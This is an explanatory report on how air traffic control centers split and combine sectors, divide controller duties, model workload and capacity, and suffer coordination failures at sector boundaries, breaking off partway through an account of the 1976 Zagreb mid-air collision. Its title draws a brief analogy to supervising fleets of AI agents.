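# Splitting sectors, combining positions and controller teams in air traffic control, and what they suggest for supervising fleets of AI agents

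## How airspace and duties are divided among controllers

Air traffic controllers work from the ground to keep aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving. They use radar to see where the aircraft are and radio to talk to pilots. Their workload varies widely over a day. A stretch of sky with two or three cargo flights in it at three in the morning may hold fifty airliners at eight. Control centers respond by dividing the airspace into more or fewer pieces and assigning more or fewer controllers to each piece. People who oversee many AI agents at once have a related problem, because the amount of attention the agents need also rises and falls.

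Tower controllers handle the runway, approach controllers handle the climb and descent near an airport, and en route controllers handle the long middle part of a flight. An en route controller watches a screen that shows each aircraft as a symbol, with its call sign, altitude and speed beside it. The controller looks for aircraft whose paths will bring them too close together, and tells a pilot to turn, climb, descend or change speed to keep them apart. The controller also answers pilots' requests, keeps the computer record of each flight up to date, and agrees with neighboring controllers how aircraft will cross from one piece of airspace to the next.

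### Sectors, areas and centers

A sector is a block of airspace with its own radio frequency, under one controller or one small team. Sectors have floors and ceilings, so they can be stacked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, has two relevant standing orders: JO 7110.65, the rulebook for controllers, and JO 7210.3, on running facilities. Under *En Route Operations and Services*, part of JO 7210.3, managers size sectors by traffic volume and flow, radio and radar coverage, the amount of coordination needed and several other factors. They should draw boundaries that keep long stretches of an airway inside one sector and spread the workload evenly. They must also plan from the start for sectors to be consolidated, or merged.

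En route controllers work in buildings called Air Route Traffic Control Centers, or centers. According to Lee, Mogford and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Operational Airspace Sectorization Integrated System (OASIS) Advisory Tool*, a US center typically handles traffic above 10,000 feet and divides its airspace into "areas of specialization", generally of six to nine sectors each. Controllers have to stay in practice on the sectors in their own area. When one area gets busy, idle controllers from another area usually cannot help, because they are not qualified on its sectors.

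Each area has an area supervisor, who decides when to split or combine sectors and when to add a second controller. Under the FAA's *Watch Supervision*, an en route supervisor normally oversees only one area. A facility can get approval, renewable each year, for a supervisor to take on one more. The supervisor may then oversee both at once only with a direct line of sight to each, and only during the midnight shift or at other times specified in the approval. If no supervisor is available, a qualified controller acts as controller-in-charge. A controller who works a watch alone also does the supervising.

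### Who does what in a sector

The executive controller talks to the aircraft in a sector and keeps them apart. The planner controller looks ahead for conflicts and agrees with controllers in other sectors on the conditions under which aircraft will enter and leave. Martins, Finck and colleagues, in *Feasibility study of Flight Centric Mode of Operations*, describe this pair as the normal European sector team, with the planner also acting as a "second pair of eyes" and a backup for the executive.

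US controllers long spoke of the "R-side" and the "D-side" of a sector. The FAA notice *Administration of Facilities; En Route Operations and Services* replaced these terms with "Radar" and "Radar Associate", but the older ones survive in conversation and in research papers. From here on, this report uses the European names for the American roles too.

| Role | United States | Europe | Main duties |
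| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive controller | Radar controller, R-side | Executive controller, tactical controller | Talks to pilots, keeps aircraft apart |
| Planner controller | Radar associate, D-side (nearest match) | Planning controller | Agrees entry and exit conditions, looks ahead for conflicts |
| Area supervisor | Operations supervisor, front line manager | Supervisor | Splits and combines sectors, adds second controllers |

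The radar associate corresponds only loosely to the planner. Under the FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities*, the radar controller and the radar associate must both ensure separation, and either may initiate control instructions. The radar controller handles the radios and the automated handoffs. The radar associate handles the telephone lines to other sectors, the non-automated handoffs and the flight data. A third person, the radar coordinator, can join a very busy sector. But the FAA says that there are "no absolute divisions of responsibilities", and that the tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people do them. A controller working a sector alone therefore does both the planner's job and the executive's.

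A position is a workstation with a defined set of duties, and one person staffs it at a time. In a combined position, one person works two or more sectors or sets of duties.

### Handoff, point-out, position relief and reconfiguration

Responsibility for traffic can move in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose an airliner is flying east at 36,000 feet through a sector called West High, which borders a sector called East High.

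A pilot asks to detour around a thunderstorm on the route. The detour will cross a corner of East High for a few miles and then return to West High. To spare everyone two changes of radio frequency within a few minutes, the West High controller uses a point-out. Under the rules in the FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification*, that controller identifies the aircraft to the East High controller and gets approval before it crosses the boundary. The pilot stays on West High's frequency. The East High controller must keep the other traffic in East High clear of the aircraft and can set restrictions on it. Once the point-out is approved, the West High controller needs the East High controller's agreement for any further change to the aircraft's path, altitude or speed.

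Half an hour later the airliner leaves West High for good. This time there is a handoff, the transfer of responsibility for an aircraft from one sector to the next. West High's controller starts the handoff, usually through the computer, and must complete it before the aircraft reaches the boundary. East High's controller checks that the symbol on the screen is the right aircraft, imposes any restriction needed for a safe entry, and accepts. West High's controller then settles any remaining conflict on the near side of the boundary, passes on whatever the text block does not show (a heading, for instance), and tells the pilot to change frequency. Each controller can impose restrictions and must comply with the other's unless they agree otherwise, so the pilot may briefly be talking to East High while a restriction from West High still applies.

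When the controller of East High is due for a break, another controller takes over the position, a transfer called position relief. The airliner stays in the same sector and on the same frequency, and the pilot may notice only that the voice has changed. Appendix A of the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) divides position relief into four steps. The incoming controller first previews the position by reading the status displays, listening to the radio and matching the traffic to the flight data. The two controllers then hold a spoken briefing on weather, traffic, anything abnormal and, where the equipment does not already show it, which aircraft are on the frequency. Next, the incoming controller states that he or she has the position, and the transfer takes effect at that moment. Finally, the outgoing controller stays for a while to check for omissions. The two are equally responsible for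 the briefing, and since July 2026 the order has required them to use the facility's checklist.

Late in the evening the area supervisor merges the two sectors. This is a reconfiguration, a change in which sectors are open and who works them. As Lee and colleagues describe the US procedure, the supervisor keeps one sector active and makes the others inactive, and the controller at the active sector takes control of all the aircraft. A reconfiguration therefore resembles a handoff, because all of a sector's aircraft pass from one controller to another at once, and a position relief, because the people involved have to brief each other. The FAA asks for extra care whenever more than one person takes over or gives up a position at the same time, and gives combining and "decombining" positions as its example.

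### Why controller time is the limit

En route, controllers usually run out of time to talk to pilots, watch for conflicts and coordinate with neighboring sectors before the airspace runs out of room. US en route controllers normally keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. By that rule alone, a square of sky 100 nautical miles on each side would have room for about 400 aircraft at a single altitude. Aircraft cross, climb and turn, so no sector could hold that many, but real sectors don't come close. When Martins and colleagues simulated conventional sectors over Hungary, medium traffic meant 10 to 12 aircraft in a sector and heavy traffic 14 to 16, with two controllers per sector. Majumdar and Polak (2001), in *Estimating capacity of Europe's airspace using a simulation model*, called controller workload the limiting factor in European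 airspace and expected it to remain so despite new technology. The NASA engineer Heinz Erzberger, in *Transforming the NAS*, reached the same conclusion about American airspace while designing a system to carry two or three times the traffic. Bad weather also lowers a sector's capacity partly by adding to controllers' work, which is how Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007) treat it in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*. Near a busy airport, the spacing between arrivals on a runway can easily be the tighter limit.

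Workload intensity is the fraction of a controller's available time that tasks take up. Sector capacity is the number of aircraft that can be in a sector at once before workload intensity exceeds the highest safe level. European centers often state capacity instead as the number of flights that may enter a sector per hour.

### Four ways to change capacity over a day

When traffic threatens to exceed a sector's capacity, a center can limit it by delaying departures, rerouting flights or keeping them at lower altitudes. Those measures delay flights or make them burn more fuel. The alternative is to change how much controller attention is available. The supervisor can split the airspace among more executive controllers, add a second controller to a sector, have one planner serve several sectors, or combine positions. The last two free controllers to rest or work elsewhere.

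An invented example shows all four in one day. Two high sectors, West High and East High, sit above two low sectors, West Low and East Low.

| Time | What the supervisor does | Sectors open | Controllers working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 03:00 | Keeps the night configuration | 1 | 1 |
| 05:30 | Adds a planner | 1 | 2 |
| 06:45 | Splits the airspace | 4 | 8 |
| 10:30 | Shares each planner between two sectors | 4 | 6 |
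| 22:30 | Combines everything again | 1 | 1 |

At three in the morning, one controller works all four sectors as a single large sector and does both the executive's and the planner's jobs. Real night configurations look much like this. Lee and colleagues show that Kansas City Center combines its daytime sectors at night, both horizontally and vertically.

The first departures of the morning bring more calls to and from neighboring sectors, so at 05:30 the supervisor adds a planner. The sector's boundaries stay the same, and pilots stay on the same frequency. The planner takes over the phone calls and looks ahead at upcoming traffic, which leaves the executive controller more time for the radio. The supervisor could have split the sector instead, as US supervisors can do either when traffic grows. The choice depends on the available staff as well as the traffic.

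By 06:45 a second person is no longer enough, because there is still only one frequency and only one person can speak on it at a time. The supervisor splits the airspace back into its four daytime sectors, each with its own frequency and its own pair of controllers. US supervisors choose among boundaries that the facility has defined beforehand, and often split the airspace at a particular altitude, because many of the aircraft on a busy route fly the same track at different heights. Each executive now has fewer aircraft, but every flight that crosses one of the new boundaries needs a handoff that it did not need before. Martins and colleagues note this drawback of smaller sectors, and also that each controller has less room to maneuver aircraft.

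After the morning peak there is still too much traffic to merge the sectors, but the planners have time to spare. At 10:30 one planner takes both western sectors and another takes both eastern ones, which frees the other two planners. The four executives keep their own airspace and frequencies. This departs from the standard American pattern, because the FAA classifies an ordinary radar sector as one radar position and one radar associate. A planner responsible for more than one sector is a multi-sector planner, whether supporting particular executives, as here, or managing the flow of traffic through a larger block of airspace.

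Over the evening the supervisor combines positions step by step until one controller again has the whole block. Centers usually plan such a day in advance with an opening scheme, a timetable that lists which sectors will be open at each hour and in which combinations. Changes in traffic can upset this plan, as can storms that close routes in one sector and push aircraft into the next, equipment failures, and controllers leaving their positions for training or other duties.

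When one controller works an operational area alone at night, nobody nearby will notice if that person stops responding. The FAA therefore requires controllers who send aircraft to such an area between midnight and 5 a.m. to coordinate by telephone or get a positive acknowledgment through the computer, such as a keystroke that accepts the handoff. If no answer comes, they must find out at once what has happened to the receiving controller. Facilities can suspend the procedure when traffic picks up.

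## Why splitting a sector does not double its capacity

Splitting a sector gives two teams of controllers the airspace that one team handled before. The two teams can handle more aircraft than one could, but fewer than twice as many, because only part of a team's work shrinks with its sector. In 2007, Welch and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory published a model that separates that part from the rest and can be used to calculate how much capacity a split should add.

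### The workload equation

If a task takes 15 seconds and comes up once a minute, it fills a quarter of a controller's time. The workload intensity is the sum of these fractions over all tasks. The model sorts tasks into four types by what makes them more frequent.

- Background tasks, such as adjusting displays, talking to the supervisor and checking the weather forecast, take the same time however many aircraft there are.
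- Transition tasks come up once for each aircraft that passes through. They include accepting the handoff, answering the pilot's first call and reading the flight plan.
- Recurring tasks come up again and again while an aircraft is in the sector. The controller scans the traffic, checks that each aircraft is where it should be, and steers it around storms.
- Conflict tasks come up when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. The controller has to notice, turn one of them, and later put it back on its route.

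With an average of N aircraft in the sector, the workload intensity G is:

G = Gb + τt·N/T + τr·N/P + τc·B·N(N+1)/Q

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a typical sector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gb | Fraction of time that background tasks take | 0.1 |
| τt | Time for the transition tasks of one aircraft | 15 seconds |
| T | Average time an aircraft spends in the sector | 1,200 seconds |
| τr | Time for one round of recurring tasks on one aircraft | 2 seconds |
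| P | Time between rounds | 300 seconds |
| τc | Time to deal with one conflict | 50 seconds |
| B | Constant that sets how often conflicts arise | 0.28 cubic nautical miles per second |
| Q | Volume of the sector | 10,000 cubic nautical miles |

The conflict term is based on a box around each aircraft that reaches seven nautical miles to either side and 1,000 feet above and below. As the aircraft closes on the others at an average of 440 knots, the box sweeps out about 0.56 cubic nautical miles of air per second, and a conflict occurs whenever another aircraft is in that air. N aircraft form roughly N²/2 pairs, so conflicts arise at a rate of about 0.28·N²/Q per second. The equation has N(N+1) instead of N² because the number of aircraft varies around its average, and busy moments add more conflicts than quiet ones remove.

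A sector is full when G reaches the highest level that controllers can safely sustain. Welch and colleagues set this limit at 0.8, based on D. K. Schmidt's simulations in the 1970s, in which controllers reported that a sector had reached its maximum load when tasks filled 80 percent of their time. The limit is below 100 percent because tasks arrive irregularly and have to wait for one another. In the simplest textbook queue, the average wait is four times the average task length when the person serving the queue is busy 80 percent of the time, and nine times at 90 percent.

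The exact limit is uncertain, and some researchers put it nearer 0.7. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control* (2011), report that delays in Schmidt's work rose steeply between 65 and 75 percent. In their own experiment, 28 students with no controller training set the speeds of simulated aircraft. Errors rose gradually, with no sharp threshold, from about 28 percent of decisions when the students had been busy a third of the time to about 36 percent when they had been busy nine tenths of the time. A limit of 0.7 lowers the number of aircraft a sector can hold, but splitting the sector still raises capacity by almost the same percentage.

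### One sector becomes two

The figures from here on are this report's own calculations from the published values. With the values in the table, G reaches 0.8 at 16.2 aircraft. At that point, conflicts take up 39 percent of the team's time, transition tasks 20 percent, recurring tasks 11 percent and background tasks 10 percent.

Suppose the supervisor cuts this sector in half across the flow of traffic, so that every aircraft flies through one half and then the other. At first the traffic stays the same, and each team has about eight aircraft. Its recurring work halves. Its conflict work also roughly halves, because there are a quarter as many pairs of aircraft, but each pair shares half the space and so meets twice as often. Its transition work doesn't change, because every aircraft still enters each half and each arrival still takes 15 seconds. Background work also stays the same. Each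 team's workload intensity therefore drops from 80 percent to 56 percent, rather than to the 40 percent it would reach if all the work halved.

Each half can then take 10.8 aircraft before its team is back at the limit, so the two halves together can take 21.6, 34 percent more than the undivided sector.

The supervisor could instead split the sector along the flow of traffic, like the line between two lanes of a road. Each aircraft stays in one half for the full 20 minutes and each team gets half the arrivals, so each team's transition work halves as well. The two halves hold 24.7 aircraft. Splitting by altitude has the same effect in the model if the aircraft fly level, which helps explain why US centers so often split sectors that way.

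| Arrangement | Aircraft per team | Aircraft in total | Gain over one sector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sector | 16.2 | 16.2 | – |
| Two, cut across the flow | 10.8 | 21.6 | 34% |
| Two, cut along the flow | 12.3 | 24.7 | 53% |
| Four, all cuts across the flow | 6.9 | 27.7 | 71% |
| Four, one cut each way | 8.3 | 33.3 | 106% |
| Four, all cuts along the flow | 9.2 | 36.6 | 127% |

Doubling a sector's capacity takes four teams, and even four are not enough if every cut runs across the flow of traffic, because three such cuts leave each team handling fewer than half as many aircraft as the original team did. Welch and colleagues point out that full sectors need teams of about the same size whether the sectors are large or small. Small sectors therefore use more controllers per aircraft.

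### Why capacity grows with the square root of volume

A controller who had only recurring tasks could handle the same number of aircraft in a sector of any size, so splitting the sector would double capacity. If the controller had only conflict tasks, workload would depend on N²/Q, and capacity would grow with the square root of the volume. Each half of the sector could then hold about 71 percent as many aircraft as the whole did, for a total of 141 percent. If the controller had only transition tasks, a cut across the flow would add no capacity, because both teams would have to handle every aircraft in the stream. The gain from a split therefore depends on the mix of these tasks, and this also matters for fleets of AI agents.

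If sectors have the same shape and height, the capacity that transition work allows also grows with the square root of sector volume. This is because the time an aircraft spends in a sector grows with the sector's length, which grows with the square root of its volume. Conflicts and transitions make up most of the work in the 2007 model, so overall capacity follows the square root fairly closely. Recurring work makes capacity slightly lower than that in large sectors.

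A sector's capacity also depends on its shape. Two real sectors have nearly equal volumes, a little over 10,000 cubic nautical miles each. The one in Washington Center's airspace is about 170 nautical miles long and has a modeled capacity of 16.3 aircraft. The one in Atlanta Center's airspace is closer to square, about 80 miles long, and has a modeled capacity of 12.9. Aircraft cross the shorter sector in less time, so new aircraft enter it more often for the same number on the controllers' screen, and the controllers have more arrivals to handle.

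Welch and colleagues compared the model with traffic in 455 sectors, mostly in the northeastern United States. For each sector they took the busiest five minutes of three clear weekdays. Only ten sectors held more aircraft than the model allowed, and only two exceeded the limit by more than two aircraft. One of those two, an unusual sector around Toronto's main airport, exceeded it by eight. This is decent evidence that the model's upper limit is about right. It is weaker evidence about splits, because most sectors never came near their limits, and the study compared different sectors instead of the same airspace before and after a split.

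### How much handoffs really cost

The usual explanation for the diminishing return is coordination. In *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control*, Mogford, Guttman and colleagues (1995) repeat a warning from the psychologist V. D. Hopkin that making sectors smaller becomes self-defeating once the extra coordination outweighs the reduction in other work. Several of the studies they review closely link coordination to workload or difficulty. In simulations that Earl Stein ran in 1985, ten controllers rated their workload every minute, and the numbers of outgoing and incoming handoffs were two of the four measures that best predicted the ratings. When 97 controllers at Chicago Center rated what made their sectors difficult, frequent coordination was among the factors they cited most. Citing the same review, the MITRE Corporation's *User-Efficient Airspace Boundary Specification for Air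 Traffic Control Facilities* (2013) ranks coordination as the second-largest source of complexity, after the number of flights that need clearances.

None of this measures how much work one more boundary adds. Busy sectors have more handoffs because they have more traffic, so handoffs will correlate with workload even if each one is easy. Controllers may also find coordination difficult for reasons other than the time it takes, such as having to interrupt another task.

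Setting the transition time to zero in the workload equation, as if handoffs and first calls took no time, tests the claim. The gain from cutting a sector across the flow then rises only from 34 to 45 percent, so most of the shortfall from doubling comes from conflicts. This result depends on one set of task times, which the researchers at Lincoln Laboratory have revised more than once.

*En Route Sector Capacity Model* (Welch, 2015) contains the largest revision. Welch took the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of the 20 centers in the continental United States and recorded the highest number of aircraft in each sector on each day. Removing some unusual cases, such as sectors near airports with extra staff, left 8,922 daily peaks. He then used a computer to test 2.56 million combinations of task times and find the one that brought the model's capacities closest to the peaks while keeping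 at least 95 percent of the peaks at or below capacity.

The best combination had a handoff time of 3.2 seconds per aircraft, covering both entry and exit, and 17 seconds of recurring work per aircraft every ten minutes. In an average sector at full capacity, with no aircraft climbing or descending, the team therefore spends 6 percent of its time on handoffs and 48 percent on recurring tasks. Conflicts took the most time only in sectors smaller than about 2,000 cubic nautical miles that were near their limit. Welch notes that these results contradict the conventional view that handoffs keep sectors from getting any smaller.

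Earlier versions of the model gave quite different estimates. *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity* (Welch, Andrews and colleagues, 2008) reports a handoff time of 28 seconds and no recurring work. *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (Welch, Cho and colleagues, 2013) reports a handoff time of 14 seconds. The next table applies each set of values to the same sector, with all aircraft in level flight.

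| Year of the fit | Handoff or transition time per aircraft | Recurring work per aircraft | Gain from a cut across the flow | Gain from a cut along the flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 15 s | 2 s every 300 s | 34% | 53% |
| 2008 | 28 s | None | 18% | 60% |
| 2013 | 14 s | 9 s every 600 s | 39% | 72% |
| 2015 | 3.2 s | 17 s every 600 s | 64% | 72% |

Splitting a sector does not come close to doubling its capacity in any version. But the gain from a cut across the flow ranges from 18 to 64 percent, mostly because of the disagreement about handoffs.

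The 2013 and 2015 versions make the most useful comparison because they started from the same 9,170 daily peaks but used different forms of the model. The 2013 version treated climbing and descending aircraft as adding to conflict work. The 2015 version treated them as adding to recurring work instead, which fitted the data better. Welch also set background work to zero, reasoning that controllers can put off housekeeping for the few minutes that a peak lasts, and changed how he scored the fit. Together these choices cut the estimated handoff time by three quarters. Within the 2015 model, handoff times from 1.6 to 5.8 seconds fit almost equally well, but the comparison with 2013 suggests that the real uncertainty is considerably wider.

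Welch and colleagues had explained the reason in 2013. Different combinations of task times can give nearly the same capacities, so peak counts alone do not determine the individual task times. In one case, average capacity changed by only 2 percent across a series of good fits, while conflict work fell by 34 percent and transition work rose by 24 percent. They warned that using the model to decide which type of work to automate relies partly on subjective choices.

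Stopwatch measurements avoid this problem. *Validation of Air Traffic Controller Workload Models* (Robertson, Grossberg and Richards, 1979) lists how long controllers took to do individual tasks. Accepting a handoff on the keyboard took 2.0 seconds, listening to a pilot call in took 2.1, starting the next handoff took 3.0, and telling the pilot to change frequency took 3.7. That adds up to 10.8 seconds per aircraft, or nearly 15 including marking paper flight strips. Today's controllers have better equipment and start most handoffs automatically, but they still have to talk to the pilot. Telling the pilot to change frequency took longer than Welch's figure for the entire handoff.

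The actual handoff time is probably longer than 3.2 seconds. Handoff work and recurring work both grow in proportion to the number of aircraft, and the fit can separate them only because aircraft spend longer in some sectors than in others, so the recurring figure may well include some handoff work. About 10 seconds seems more believable. At that value, handoffs would make splitting a sector across the traffic flow noticeably worse than splitting it along the flow, but they would not be the main reason for the diminishing return.

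### What the traffic counts leave out

Another reason to be careful with these numbers is that the peaks behind them are very short. On July 1, 2007, one of New York Center's busiest sectors reached 18 aircraft, held that number for 36 seconds, and was back to 15 within another minute. Across all 30 of the center's sectors that day, no peak above 13 aircraft lasted longer than 2.2 minutes. The fitted capacities therefore describe what an experienced team can handle for a minute or two in good conditions, and a supervisor planning for a whole hour should expect less.

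The FAA's traffic limits also affect the data. Its Monitor Alert system warns traffic managers when a sector may become overloaded, based on the average time aircraft spend in the sector. Under the rule Welch describes, a sector that takes three minutes to cross has a limit of 5 aircraft. The limit rises to 18 at eleven minutes and stays there for longer sectors, though facilities can adjust it by up to three aircraft. When managers hold traffic below these limits, the highest counts never occur. A fixed limit for long sectors also looks the same as recurring work in the data, since both stop the count from rising as sectors get longer. Some of the recurring work in the 2015 fit could therefore be an effect of the rule.

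Welch argues that the rule has little influence because managers adjust the limits to local conditions, large sectors seldom have enough traffic to reach them, and the limits for the smallest sectors are too high to restrict traffic. These points are reasonable, but he accepts that the rule still has some influence.

The equation also treats each sector in isolation, with every conflict belonging to one team, and ignores aircraft across the boundary. But when aircraft from two sectors approach each other near the boundary, both teams have to agree on what to do, and misunderstandings there have contributed to accidents. The equation also leaves out the work of changing over from one sector to two.

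Directly comparing the same airspace whole and split, with similar traffic and controllers, would settle more than another fit. Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't appear to include such a comparison. According to *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026), a sector's exact capacity depends on staff skill, shift planning, automation, geography and weather. Planning programs have to assume the effect of a split. In an example from *ASPaeroFlow* (2026), a planning method that can delay flights, reroute them or change the sectors, splitting raises the combined capacity of a small network from 5 aircraft to 6. That increase follows from the capacities the example assigns to each part of the network.

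### Choosing where to cut

The 2007 values favor a cut along the flow, but shared conflicts weaken the case for it. At the model's assumed speed of 550 knots, an aircraft covers about 183 nautical miles in 20 minutes. A sector of that length with a volume of 10,000 cubic nautical miles and a height of 10,000 feet is about 33 miles wide. If the supervisor cuts it lengthwise, 42 percent of the airspace lies within seven miles of the new boundary, where an aircraft could come into conflict with one on the other side. A cut across the middle puts 8 percent of the airspace that close to the boundary. A lengthwise cut makes sense mainly in a wide sector, or where the routes on either side are well apart. Cuts at an altitude create fewer shared conflicts as long as most aircraft stay level, because their assigned altitudes already keep them 1,000 feet apart.

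The two halves should also carry similar amounts of traffic. Otherwise one team reaches its limit while the other has time to spare. Sedov, Polishchuk and Josefsson, in *Towards Simplified Optimal Sector Splitting* (2017), proved that a single straight cut can balance both the highest and the average number of aircraft in each half over the day.

The proof starts from any point on the edge of the airspace. Exactly one straight line from that point divides the total flying distance into equal halves, which also balances the average number of aircraft if they all fly at the same speed. As the starting point moves along the edge to the other end of the original line, the cut returns to where it began, but with left and right swapped. If the left side had the higher peak at the start, it has the lower peak at the end. The difference between the two peaks changes by only one aircraft at a time,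 so it must be zero at some position along the way. The cut at that position balances both the peaks and the averages.

When Sedov and colleagues tried the method on a busy day of flights over Sweden, they found many balanced cuts and chose among them by hand. The method does not account for the direction of the flights or how many of them cross the new boundary. In the example above, a cut across the middle and a cut along the middle could both be perfectly balanced, but with the 2007 values one gives room for 21.6 aircraft and the other for 24.7. It is sensible to check balance first and then the number of flights that would cross the boundary.

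### When a sector can be split no further

In the equation, each additional cut across the flow adds less capacity than the one before. Capacity also has a ceiling. With a transition time of 15 seconds, a team that can spend at most 70 percent of its time on arrivals can accept about one aircraft every 21 seconds. Since an aircraft takes 20 minutes to cross the whole block, the block can never hold more than 56 aircraft, however many teams share it. With Welch's 3.2 seconds, the ceiling would be about 300, and something else would limit the traffic long before that.

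Under the FAA's alert rule, splitting stops helping much earlier. The undivided sector takes 20 minutes to cross and has a limit of 18 aircraft. Each half takes ten minutes and has a limit of 17, for a total of 34. Each quarter takes five minutes and has a limit of 8, for a total of 32. With the rule unadjusted, halving the sector therefore adds 16 aircraft to the total limit, and halving each half removes 2. The rule accounts only for handoff work, and in short sectors its limits are roughly proportional to the crossing time, so further cuts across the flow cannot help.

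Small sectors can also become bottlenecks. In the 2013 version of the model, traffic flow peaks at around 120 aircraft an hour in US sectors of about 5,000 cubic nautical miles. Conflicts between aircraft limit sectors of 2,000 cubic nautical miles to only about 50. The sector with the lowest hourly limit restricts traffic along the whole route, although Welch and colleagues point out that small sectors make up for this by allowing more routes through the same area.

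Controllers need distance too, especially when merging several streams of traffic into one evenly spaced line. In MITRE's simulations for *User-Efficient Airspace Boundary Specification for Air Traffic Control Facilities*, the avoidable part of the delay from merging disappeared once controllers had about 100 nautical miles to work with. Experts told the researchers that controllers could not space aircraft ten miles apart within 30 miles of departure. These results concern a whole facility's airspace, and neighboring sectors can share the job. Still, each quarter of the example sector is only 46 miles long, and the controllers would have to agree on almost every sequence.

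The smallest sector in the 2007 comparison, in Boston Center's airspace, had a volume of 58 cubic nautical miles and a peak traffic of one aircraft. Long before a sector gets that small, a supervisor who needs more capacity does better to add a second controller or reduce the traffic than to split the sector again.

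## How coordination fails at sector boundaries

A handoff may take a controller only about ten seconds, but it can go wrong in ways that have little to do with workload. When a supervisor divides airspace, each team knows everything about its own traffic but only some of what its neighbors know about theirs. In a boundary failure, each team acts reasonably on what it knows, but nobody knows about the whole conflict.

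In an ordinary missed conflict, one controller has all the information but doesn't notice the danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described such a case in 1976, in which two aircraft nearly collided because secondary duties distracted a controller from a conflict shown clearly on his radar display. More time or a second person watching the display might well have prevented that. They may not help in a boundary failure, because even a careful controller can't see a conflict when half of it is missing from the display or the flight data. Real cases often combine the two kinds of failure, when somebody forgets a call or skips a step and other controllers then make sensible decisions without a fact they needed.

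Many of the examples below come from the *Operational Safety Study* (2015) by EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organization that coordinates air traffic across Europe. The study describes 22 events between neighboring sectors without naming the places. In nearly all of them, two aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

### How the failures happen

The simplest failure is an aircraft entering a sector without any agreement between the two sectors' controllers. In one event, storms pushed an Airbus A321 off its route and into a neighboring sector while its crew was still on the first sector's frequency. An oncoming A320 in the second sector was climbing toward it. The first sector's controllers asked their neighbors to stop the A320 at 34,000 feet, but didn't explain why. When the A320's crew later asked to climb again, the second controller couldn't get through to the first sector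 about the A321, and approved the climb anyway. The first sector then gave the A321's crew a wrong frequency, so for a while no controller could reach them. The aircraft avoided each other because both crews followed their onboard collision avoidance systems, which detect nearby aircraft and tell pilots to climb or descend.

Sometimes two controllers make an agreement and nobody tells a third whose airspace the aircraft will cross, a pattern EUROCONTROL calls sector skipping. In one incident, a business jet leaving a busy airport should have stayed low until it had passed the other traffic. To give it a faster climb, a coordinator agreed on 19,000 feet with the en route sector that would receive it. He knew he also had to call other sectors along the way, but he put the calls off because the jet was still low. Then a discussion about another aircraft distracted him, and he handed his position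 to a colleague without mentioning the jet. It climbed through airspace whose controllers had not been told about it and passed within 2.3 nautical miles and 600 feet of a turboprop.

A controller can also be responsible for an aircraft he can't talk to. Pilots normally change frequency shortly before the boundary, and the earlier they do, the longer the controller responsible for the airspace can't instruct them directly. In one event, a Boeing 777 in the middle of a busy sector had already changed to the next sector's frequency when a small jet entered at the same altitude, its crew talking to the sector above. The controller responsible for the airspace could speak to neither crew. He didn't know about the small jet, because his planner had approved its route without recording it and his screen showed it in gray, the color for other controllers' traffic. The controller who had sent the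 jet that way noticed the problem, but the warnings went to planners, who had to repeat them to the executive controllers. In six of the 22 events, the controller responsible for the airspace could talk to neither aircraft.

The reverse also happens. Controllers in another sector had accepted an A319, but its crew had not yet contacted them and did not answer two calls. Two military jets coming the other way at a similar altitude had already left the frequency. The A319 passed 900 feet above one of them. The jets weren't approved for the usual 1,000-foot spacing, so the gap should have been 2,000 feet.

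In another event, an A320 was climbing toward a zone where a small plane was dropping parachutists. The first sector's controllers handed it to a second sector without telling the unit that controlled the zone, and the second sector's controllers wrongly assumed that the first sector had done so. The two aircraft passed 2.2 nautical miles apart at the same altitude. It can be just as bad when both sides act without talking to each other. Two controllers who saw the same alert each ordered an avoiding turn, one to the left and one to the right, which turned the aircraft toward each other.

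Even when controllers talk, they may understand an agreement differently. Two planners once agreed that a regional jet would descend "after" an A319. One took this to mean that an A320 flying ahead of the A319 would be out of the way by then, so didn't mention it. The other thought the jet only had to avoid the A319. When turbulence made the crew ask for an early descent, the controller sent the jet down toward the A320.

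Finally, a conflict can form at a sector boundary or just past it. In one incident, a business jet on a shortcut was descending close to the boundary with another center while an A321 climbed toward the boundary from the other side. Each aircraft was in its own controller's airspace until the A321 crossed, 3 nautical miles from the jet and about 500 feet above it.

### Zagreb, September 10, 1976

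The deadliest boundary failure on this list happened over Zagreb, then in Yugoslavia. The control center there had divided its airspace into a lower sector up to 25,000 feet, a middle sector from there to 31,000 feet, and an upper sector above that. A British Airways Trident was flying from London to Istanbul at 33,000 feet. A DC-9 of the Yugoslav airline Inex-Adria was climbing out of Split toward Cologne. Both would cross the Zagreb radio beacon at 10:14 GMT.

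The DC-9's crew called the middle sector at 10:03. A minute later the Trident's crew called the upper sector, where Gradimir Tasić took the call. According to *Full Story of the Death of Dennis Tann*, an account named after the Trident's captain, Tasić was meant to be the assistant at that point in the shift. The controller he was assisting had left to look for a late replacement, so Tasić was handling the radio, the radar and the telephone calls to other centers by himself.

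Shortly after 10:06, the middle controller offered the DC-9 a climb to 35,000 feet because other traffic blocked the nearer altitudes. The climb would take it through the Trident's altitude, and he needed the upper sector's permission. He waved at Tasić, who was too busy to respond, so the middle sector's assistant walked over to ask. Accounts of the conversation differ. The assistant said that Tasić looked at the paper strip with the flight's details, made him wait until another aircraft had passed, and then approved the climb. *Full Story of the Death of Dennis Tann* reports that Tasić was speaking into his headset, thought the assistant was only pointing out an aircraft, and nodded. At 10:07:40 the middle controller cleared the DC-9 to climb.

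Just after 10:12 the DC-9 passed 31,000 feet. The middle controller told its crew to change to the upper sector's frequency and switch their transponder to standby. A transponder answers the radar with a code that identifies the aircraft. Switching it to standby freed the code for another flight, but it also left the DC-9 on Tasić's screen as a dot without a label. The assistant brought over the updated strip and, in his hurry, left off the arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing. Tasić now had 11 aircraft and was trying to brief the replacement, who had just arrived.

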